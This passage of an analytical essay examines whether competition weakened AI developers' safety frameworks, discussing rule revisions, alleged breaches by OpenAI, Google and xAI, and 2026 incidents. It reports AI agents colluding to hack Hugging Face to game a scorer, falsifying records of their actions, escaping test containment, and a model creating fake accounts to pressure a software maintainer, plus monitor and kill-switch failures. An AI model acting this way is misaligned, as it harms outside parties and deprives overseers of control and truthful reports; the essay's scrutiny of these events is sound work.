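To make any of these comparisons, a developer must know what its rivals' models can do and how well they are protected. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it still could not say whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, and a competitor that can't see them may conclude that they don't exist, especially if it is under pressure to release a model.

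### How total risk can rise while everyone complies

Suppose a developer did know everything about its rivals. Measuring itself against them could still make the world more dangerous, as Williams and colleagues argue. Take three firms, each with a model that has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Each firm has a rule that its next model may not be meaningfully more dangerous than the most dangerous rival model, and each regards half a percentage point as too small to matter. The firms then release new models in turn, and each uses the full allowance:

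| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3.0% |
| After one round | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| After two rounds | 3% | 3.5% | 4% | 10.1% |

The total risk has more than tripled, yet no firm has broken its rule, and none has gone more than half a percentage point beyond a competitor. An absolute limit of 1% per model would have kept the total at 3%. Each firm can sincerely believe it is keeping up its standards, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' ratchet, which also works by small steps, each team knows it is cutting safety to get ahead.

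OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would stop this leapfrogging, but it offers less protection if one firm suddenly abandons caution. Suppose A's risk jumps to 10% while B and C stay at 1%, for a total of about 12%. If B and C then loosen their safeguards until each has a risk of 9%, both are still safer than A, but the total rises to about 25%. OpenAI's clause would also require them to believe that they were not meaningfully adding to the overall risk.

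For some dangers that belief could be correct. If a terrorist can already get all the help they need from A's model, stricter safeguards at B may prevent nothing. But this is true only if the terrorist knows about A's model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually hold, particularly the last, since two models with different strengths can help an attacker more than either alone. The argument is weakest for loss of control, because each additional unsafe system is another chance to lose control.

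The law may not accept the comparison either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who develops a fatal cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all the owners liable. An AI company that recognised a risk and then weakened its safeguards because a rival did would also find it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

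### Bans on military use

Developers have loosened other limits too. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" applications from its usage policy, although it kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies and their contractors, although the models' terms generally banned military use. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change partly by citing a global competition for leadership in AI.

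That explanation is about rival countries, but defence contracts are also lucrative, so greed as well as fear could explain these reversals. The reversals are weaker evidence than the changes to safety frameworks, because a company can support its country's armed forces without believing it is accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. Developers have not all moved at the same speed, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

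### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the broadest attempt to compare AI developers on safety. Seven expert reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and the highest grade was a C+. The institute campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, so it has an interest in low grades, and reviewers with a different view of the danger might have been more generous. The grades also cover much more than safety frameworks, so they are a poor measure of whether a developer has changed a particular safety limit.

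A December 2025 study from the French nonprofit SaferAI, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. At least one company had already promised each of those practices, so it is harder to blame the low scores entirely on competition or technical difficulty. The study graded only what companies had written, so its scores don't measure how carefully they acted.

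### Honest revision or broken promise

The best defence of these revisions is that a rule obeyed only by careful developers may raise the overall risk. Suppose a careful developer's AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless rival's AI would have a 30% chance, and each developer is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 20%. If the careful developer pauses and the rival finishes first, the risk rises to 30%. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a general version of this argument when he said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models.

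The conclusion depends on two assumptions. The careful developer must stay careful while it races, because its presence makes no difference if keeping up raises its own risk to 30%. The rival must also carry on as before if the careful developer pauses. If the rival instead slowed down and cut its risk to 15%, pausing would be safer. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this kind of response when one team's limit is binding. Karnofsky expects the opposite from at least some real competitors, and no developer has stopped for long enough to test this.

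Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0, but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that keeping the promise but using the exception would have given it a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred that Anthropic change the policy openly and publish more information, though they objected that it still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without publishing the reports.

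Many critics accept part of this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and did not think Anthropic should pause merely because it had said it would. Critics object that the company benefited from a promise it wasn't prepared to keep. According to Habryka, Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and cited it when people accused Anthropic of joining the race. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, agreed that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement.

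The published text had always included the exception, so a careful reader could have known that the promise was conditional. But developers also use safety lines to tell rivals what they will do, and in a coordination game, restraint depends on rivals believing them. After such a prominent reversal, thezvi argues, Anthropic's new commitments are better described as intentions. Chris Painter of METR also warned that without the fixed thresholds to trigger an alarm, risk may increase so gradually that nobody reacts.

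The criticism became much more public on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark were among the signatories, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so the total is a poor guide to how many of them wanted Anthropic to pause.

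The reaction shows that rewriting a safety line can damage a company's reputation, which gives developers some reason to keep their promises. They may also learn from it to promise less. Other developers had also made their limits depend on competitors, but Anthropic had promised more than most and drew a statement of its own.

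## Whether developers followed their written rules

Outsiders can see how a developer has rewritten a safety rule by comparing the old text with the new, but they have more trouble establishing whether the developer obeyed the rule in force when it released a model, because most of the evidence stays inside the company. The Midas Project, an advocacy group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, has collected the best-known disputes. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the group, accuses OpenAI, Google and xAI of releasing models without doing what their own frameworks required. Each company answered that it had met its rule or that the rule did not apply.

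### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated a model High in cybersecurity for the first time. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests and completed 80% of the attacks on simulated networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out that it was.

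The dispute is about safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model works against its own developer, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. These safeguards apply to use inside OpenAI, so the alleged breach concerns what the company did with the model internally more than its sale to the public. Three passages in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bear on the question:

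| Passage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High: the risk | Describes models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" |
| Cybersecurity, High: the safeguards | Requires High-standard safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy |
| Long-range autonomy: the response | Requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category |

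In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

OpenAI's condition appears in the framework's description of the risk, not in its list of safeguards. The third passage also counts against OpenAI's reading. If an autonomous model already needs a misalignment report once it is High in any category, a cybersecurity rule that covered only autonomous models would add little. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can make in a safeguards report. That suggests OpenAI should have written the report and argued the point there, stating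 its evidence and the remaining risk, instead of treating the point as a reason no report was needed.

thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, found the rule unambiguous and concluded that OpenAI had broken it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the company's explanation unconvincing. An earlier reader was a little less sure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay from April 2025, ten months before the dispute, took a High cyber rating to require misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, but added "probably".

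Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company had to show that the model lacked autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of work in a computer terminal. thezvi objects that OpenAI should have assumed the worse case when in doubt about autonomy, as it did with cyber ability. The framework leaves such decisions to "holistic judgment", so the objection is a better argument that OpenAI was inconsistent than that it broke its rules.

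Outside testers found mixed evidence on whether GPT-5.3-Codex could carry out long cyber operations on its own. *Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model completed none of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios and repeatedly failed to reason coherently from one stage to the next. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI itself wrote that the results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

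OpenAI had monitored its staff's coding agents for five months and saw little sign of misalignment. But it checked the records only afterwards, so it could not have stopped a harmful action. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. If the critics have read the rule correctly, OpenAI's description of its monitoring makes it hard to argue that the company complied.

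In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a company spokesperson said that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" and that its internal experts had confirmed the judgment about autonomy. California had made such frameworks legally binding a month before the release, but the state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The state did sue OpenAI in November 2026, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". But that case centres on a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in July and rests on unfair-competition and nuisance law, so the court may never decide what the framework required in February.

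On the text alone, the critics have the stronger case. It is less clear that competition caused the alleged violation. Nolan describes the model as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI programming, and a release on the same day as a rival's looks like a race. But nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI chose its reading of the rule to release sooner, and the company could have misread its own badly drafted document.

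### Google and the updated Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for difficult reasoning problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

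The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any evaluations of the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further evaluations and that they showed the updated mode was safe. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro and a safety document for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, and that the public had used a frontier model for seven days with no published evaluation.

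The inference is plausible, but the timing alone does not prove it. The difference between the two scores also overstates the update's effect, because some of it comes from Deep Think spending more computation on each question than Gemini 3 Pro. The previous Deep Think is a fairer comparison. A large rise in reasoning ability would still seem to be a "material increase in performance", whether or not it made the model more dangerous.

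If Google did run additional evaluations, it may have done everything the quoted sentence requires. The complaint would then be that it didn't share the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the release was careful. thezvi, who thinks Google is at least trying to be safe, called the lack of any safety discussion at the launch "rather unacceptable".

### xAI and the 50% limit

xAI's rule was the clearest of the three because it contained a number. Its framework of August 2025 set a limit based on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will lie under pressure. By Gallagher's account, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time. One week after publishing the rule, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

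xAI replied that the model was for coding, so the limit did not apply. There is some sense in this, since a test of honest answers to general questions may matter less for a tool that mostly writes programs. But xAI could have written the exemption into the framework, and it had finished that document only days earlier. Gallagher also argues that a coding agent may pose a greater risk of loss of control than a chatbot. It acts on real computer systems, and a user who asks whether it has finished a job or changed a file depends on a true answer.

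The dispute is therefore about which models the limit covered. Nobody disputes the dishonesty figure, because xAI measured and published it. Of the three cases, this looks most like a plain breach. Habit explained NASA's slow acceptance of damaged O-rings, but it cannot explain this case, because xAI had no time to form one.

The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. The limit may have worked, leading xAI to improve the model until it complied, or xAI may have trained the model just enough to pass that particular test. A single score isn't enough to tell which. Gallagher does not link any of the three releases to actual harm.

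### Promises to governments

Disputes over single releases are a poor guide to how often companies comply, because they attract attention when something seems to have gone wrong. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) examines compliance more broadly. It covers sixteen companies that made eight promises to the US government, beginning in July 2023, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. The researchers turned the promises into a detailed scoring scheme and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

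OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. The seven companies that signed first averaged about 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged about 45%. Part of this gap may be because the second group included firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, whose main business is not frontier models. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16.

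A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its models. The company may still have protected them. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, so a low score is weaker evidence of what they did on security than on other commitments. But without revealing how their defences work, they could disclose that an outside auditor had checked them. A promise that outsiders can't check also does little to reassure a rival, even if the company is keeping it.

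The promise made in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check. Several signatories missed the deadline. xAI published a draft that month, but Gallagher describes it as largely placeholders, and the fuller version came six months late. Z.ai still had no framework more than a year after the deadline.

Publishing a document takes little effort and gives competitors no advantage, so a company can hardly blame competition for failing to do it. The more demanding promise, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above an intolerable level, is much harder to check. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) reports independent experts' view that companies' implementation of their frameworks can be mixed and that outsiders struggle to verify it.

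### How long companies test

Shorter safety testing is one likely sign that competition is weakening compliance. In April 2025, the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* cited eight anonymous people familiar with OpenAI's testing, who said that staff and outside groups now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

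Named sources describe milder problems. METR wrote that same month that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with only simple tools. In February 2026 Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, pointed out that Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the system evaluating it because time was short. Anthropic itself had warned that a misaligned model could in this way influence "the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

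OpenAI also gave its reason for faster testing in its 2025 framework, which says the company can now release better models more often and so needs evaluations that suit "a faster cadence of model deployment". Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, wants more evidence, slower tests follow, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.

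This supports the claim that testing has become faster, but not necessarily that it has become worse. An automated test can cover in an afternoon what once took people weeks. But it measures a substitute for the dangerous ability, and studies that could show whether the substitute is any good take longer than the gap between releases. Total hours can also be misleading. OpenAI's testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, but they used earlier models, before the final one was ready.

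### Who decides that a company has complied

The same testers found six complete "universal jailbreaks", prompts that reliably get a model to give forbidden help across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. Its method succeeded on 78% of forbidden requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI decided that the testers' six jailbreaks did not block the release, because it had other layers of protection and would fix the faults.

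That may have been a reasonable decision, and it broke no rule. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice. A company that writes the standard, runs the tests and decides what counts as passing can get almost any result and still comply with its own rules. In July 2026 critics told Fortune (2026) that an internal OpenAI model appeared to have reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. The framework requires a halt to development at that level, but only if OpenAI itself rates the model Critical.

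Researchers outside the company may not be neutral either. After Noam Brown of OpenAI criticised Anthropic for improvising its decision to release Claude Opus 4.6, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the objection applied at least as much to OpenAI's judgment about autonomy. Brown and Calvin could make these criticisms only because the companies had described how they reached their decisions.

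Counting violations tends to make the more open companies look worse. xAI's breach was easy to see because the company had published both a limit and a score, and thezvi notes that OpenAI got into trouble partly because it had made a good commitment and was honest about what it had done. A company that has vague rules, or loosens a rule before a release, will have a cleaner record without being any safer. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate, much less detailed framework to satisfy California's law, so it could breach its main policy without necessarily breaking the law.

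Outsiders may also be unaware of many incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Losing control of an agent does not always breach a framework, and the figures come from one side of a lawsuit. But if the figures are right, anyone relying on OpenAI's public disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

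## What happened in 2026 when developers reached their limits

The events of 2026 were the first real test of the argument's later steps. AI agents broke into computer systems outside the companies testing them. Developers also held back models, stopped training runs and refused a powerful customer, even though doing so hurt them somewhat.

### Two models held back in part

In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Those organisations could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said it was unclear how much the model improved the ability to find flaws in practice.

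Anthropic temporarily gave up general sales of the model, and it has not said how much revenue it lost. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The delay gave defenders a head start of about two months. The restriction is good evidence that a developer with close rivals will delay revenue because of a danger it takes seriously. But Anthropic justified the restriction by the model's abilities, so it doesn't show whether the company would have done the same only because a policy required it.

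The Chinese developer Moonshot weakened the dangerous ability itself by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

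Moonshot was not among the twelve companies that METR found to have a safety framework in December 2025, so a developer may show some restraint without having published safety limits. The restraint also seems to have done Moonshot little commercial harm, since Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December. But Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, so anyone can now run a model that is far better at hacking than its predecessor, and Moonshot can't withdraw it.

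### The attack on Hugging Face

The year's most serious known failure began on 8 July, when OpenAI started a large test of its models' hacking ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents in environments that were supposed to be isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

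The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out the answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack went beyond their tasks. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR assessed, an agent had also falsified the record of its own actions, always on a small scale.

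Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, KQED reported. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The known harm, a break-in at one technology company and damage to OpenAI's security, was serious but very far from a catastrophe.

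It is hard to show that OpenAI had exceeded one of its stated limits. The company rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, High rather than Critical for cybersecurity. A High model needed safeguards before release, but this was an internal test. If the critics of GPT-5.3-Codex have read the framework correctly, large-scale internal use of a High model also required safeguards against misalignment, though a test may not count as use.

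The case also fits the argument's five links badly because the harm came from a test, before any decision about whether to release the models. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Limits on release can't prevent that kind of accident, and more testing can make such accidents more likely if the test environment is weak.

METR's evidence about the agents is unusually good, because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the records. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information, though METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The investigation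 concentrated on what the agents did and offers little evidence about why OpenAI's defences were so weak. It did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its plans for fixing the problems.

### Whether competition weakened the defences

A month after the attack, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave part of the answer. It explained that the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. Raising its security standards had since caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

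Safety work therefore slowed OpenAI down, as it does in the models of a race, and a company with close rivals had a reason to do less of it. But no published record shows anyone at OpenAI deciding to leave out a protection to keep up with a competitor. The company may instead have failed to imagine that its agents would find each other and cooperate.

In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (quoted in AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta considers OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and its conduct a public nuisance. He wants a judge to make the company change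 its practices and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

The demand for profits is aimed at greed, because a company has less reason to risk other people's safety if it expects to lose whatever it gains by doing so. However, the court has not yet decided whether Bonta is right about what OpenAI knew.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Anthropic's incidents support his point that the challenge isn't unique to OpenAI, but competition could still be a cause. The same pressure could have led companies to neglect the same precautions, or the new technology could have surprised them all. Internal messages and budgets could help show which explanation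 is right, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways to obtain them.

### Smaller incidents, slowly discovered

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Other agents went beyond their instructions on American government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found access keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information, and others that reposted public information from the Securities and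 Exchange Commission elsewhere online.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. The same partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but somebody had mistakenly connected the test environment to the real internet.

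Two more reports came out in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on a server without permission, worked around restrictions on data or submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers a model that sent the Philadelphia police false information about unsolved murders.

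The other report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), covers the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute found that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

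Commercial rivalry can't easily explain how that test was set up. The institute is a public body with no product to sell, and it deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. Rivalry might still have affected how Anthropic trained the model, but Anthropic's report doesn't show that it did.

None of these smaller incidents clearly involved a developer crossing a line in its safety framework, and none did great damage. What should worry people more is how long it often took for those responsible or affected to find out:

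| Incident | Known harm | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| January: Claude Opus 4.6 in a hacking test | Unauthorised access to an outside system | Anthropic found it in August |
| June: OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | Minor direct effects | Australia's government learned of it in September |
| July: OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Break-in at a company | OpenAI made the connection days after Hugging Face had stopped it |
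| July: Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Philadelphia police | A false tip, marked as spam | Two months passed before Anthropic detected and reported it |
| September: OpenAI agent and a public chatbot | None known | OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes |

The last row comes from *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The alert was a great improvement, but it is limited evidence of how well the monitoring works, because a company usually learns quickly only of the incidents its monitor catches. Incidents the monitor misses may not come to light for months, if ever.

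Anthropic's search shows how easily an honest count can be incomplete. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing records for METR, staff found a fourth in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. If the company hadn't been assembling those records for an outsider, it might have published a final total of three. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system the company has since built that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs.

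### OpenAI stops at its own limit

In August, OpenAI provided the clearest case of a developer reaching a written safety limit and doing roughly what it had promised. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

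As its framework required, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models planned for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the two-week stop the company's first pause of AI development over safety, though in July OpenAI had already paused internal use of a long-running model after the model worked around a security check.

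OpenAI acted without proof of the danger because it could not rule the danger out, the reverse of what happened on the night before Challenger's launch. Its promise also visibly affected a valuable product, which is strong evidence against the view that developers will always find a way around their limits.

The stop was still partial, and OpenAI controlled its terms. Some training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met the new rules, and the company decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and set out the stronger safeguards for release. By then the company was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so the rule that had just worked may be changed or dropped.

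The second pause followed an accident. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions and contacted a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI stopped the training run once the main assumption of its safety case had failed. On 25 September it announced that it was also pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It ended the pause on 1 October.

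According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch had also failed. Its later changes address both faults. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out protections for research, internal use and public release. The company now trains frontier models offline, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) also reports. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new defences, and their findings included escapes and new routes to the internet, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

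OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. But OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

### What the pauses cost

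OpenAI has described its pauses as carrying a competitive cost, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It hasn't published a figure, and it has an interest in making the cost sound large. The September pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service that lets other companies use OpenAI's models, so the company kept earning money from what it had already built. Firms that stop for good in Fudenberg and Koh's model also keep earning from what they have built. OpenAI did lose its entire investment in the training run in which the agent had escaped, because it decided never to restart that run.

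The first pause lasted two weeks, and the second ended six days after OpenAI announced it. Both were too short to show whether a rival would overtake a developer that stopped for longer. The rivals' reaction was also ambiguous. In August Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause while its own safeguards held, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios noted that both companies were slowing some work but "neither is stopping".

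北京商报 reports that Anthropic, after its own incidents, moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training. So Anthropic did not simply use OpenAI's pause to get ahead, though it was reacting to its own failures at least as much as to OpenAI's restraint. By the end of September the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown.

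### A limit that a customer tried to remove

Anthropic held most firmly to a limit when the pressure came from a customer, the Pentagon. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and when Anthropic kept insisting on them, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company asked for a new hearing in October. But in August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. *Supply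 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings.

Anthropic kept these two military limits in the same year that it dropped its promise to pause, and differences between the commitments help explain why. The military limits named particular uses, so Anthropic could tell exactly when it would be crossing them, while a promise to pause is vaguer about when it applies. Anthropic lost a customer and faced a legal fight for keeping the limits, but it did not have to stop improving its models while others went on. The dispute even seems to have brought it new users, since its app rose in Apple's chart. A promise to pause threatens a company's position far more directly. This comparison rests on one company, but the pattern is what models of a race would predict.

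It also shows that a government, which many people expect to enforce limits on AI, can pressure a developer to abandon its own limits. The government's pressure on Anthropic would have existed even if the company had had no competitors.

### What the lack of a catastrophe can show

None of the year's incidents led to a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that the next one won't. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If that figure is right, and each incident carried an independent 2% chance of disaster, there was still about a 20% chance that 80 incidents would pass without one. The incidents also involved different models, and an agent that can do little damage today is a poor guide to what a more capable one could do. NASA's managers made a similar mistake before the Challenger disaster, when they treated the shuttle's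 safe return from earlier flights with damaged O-rings as evidence that it was safe to keep flying.

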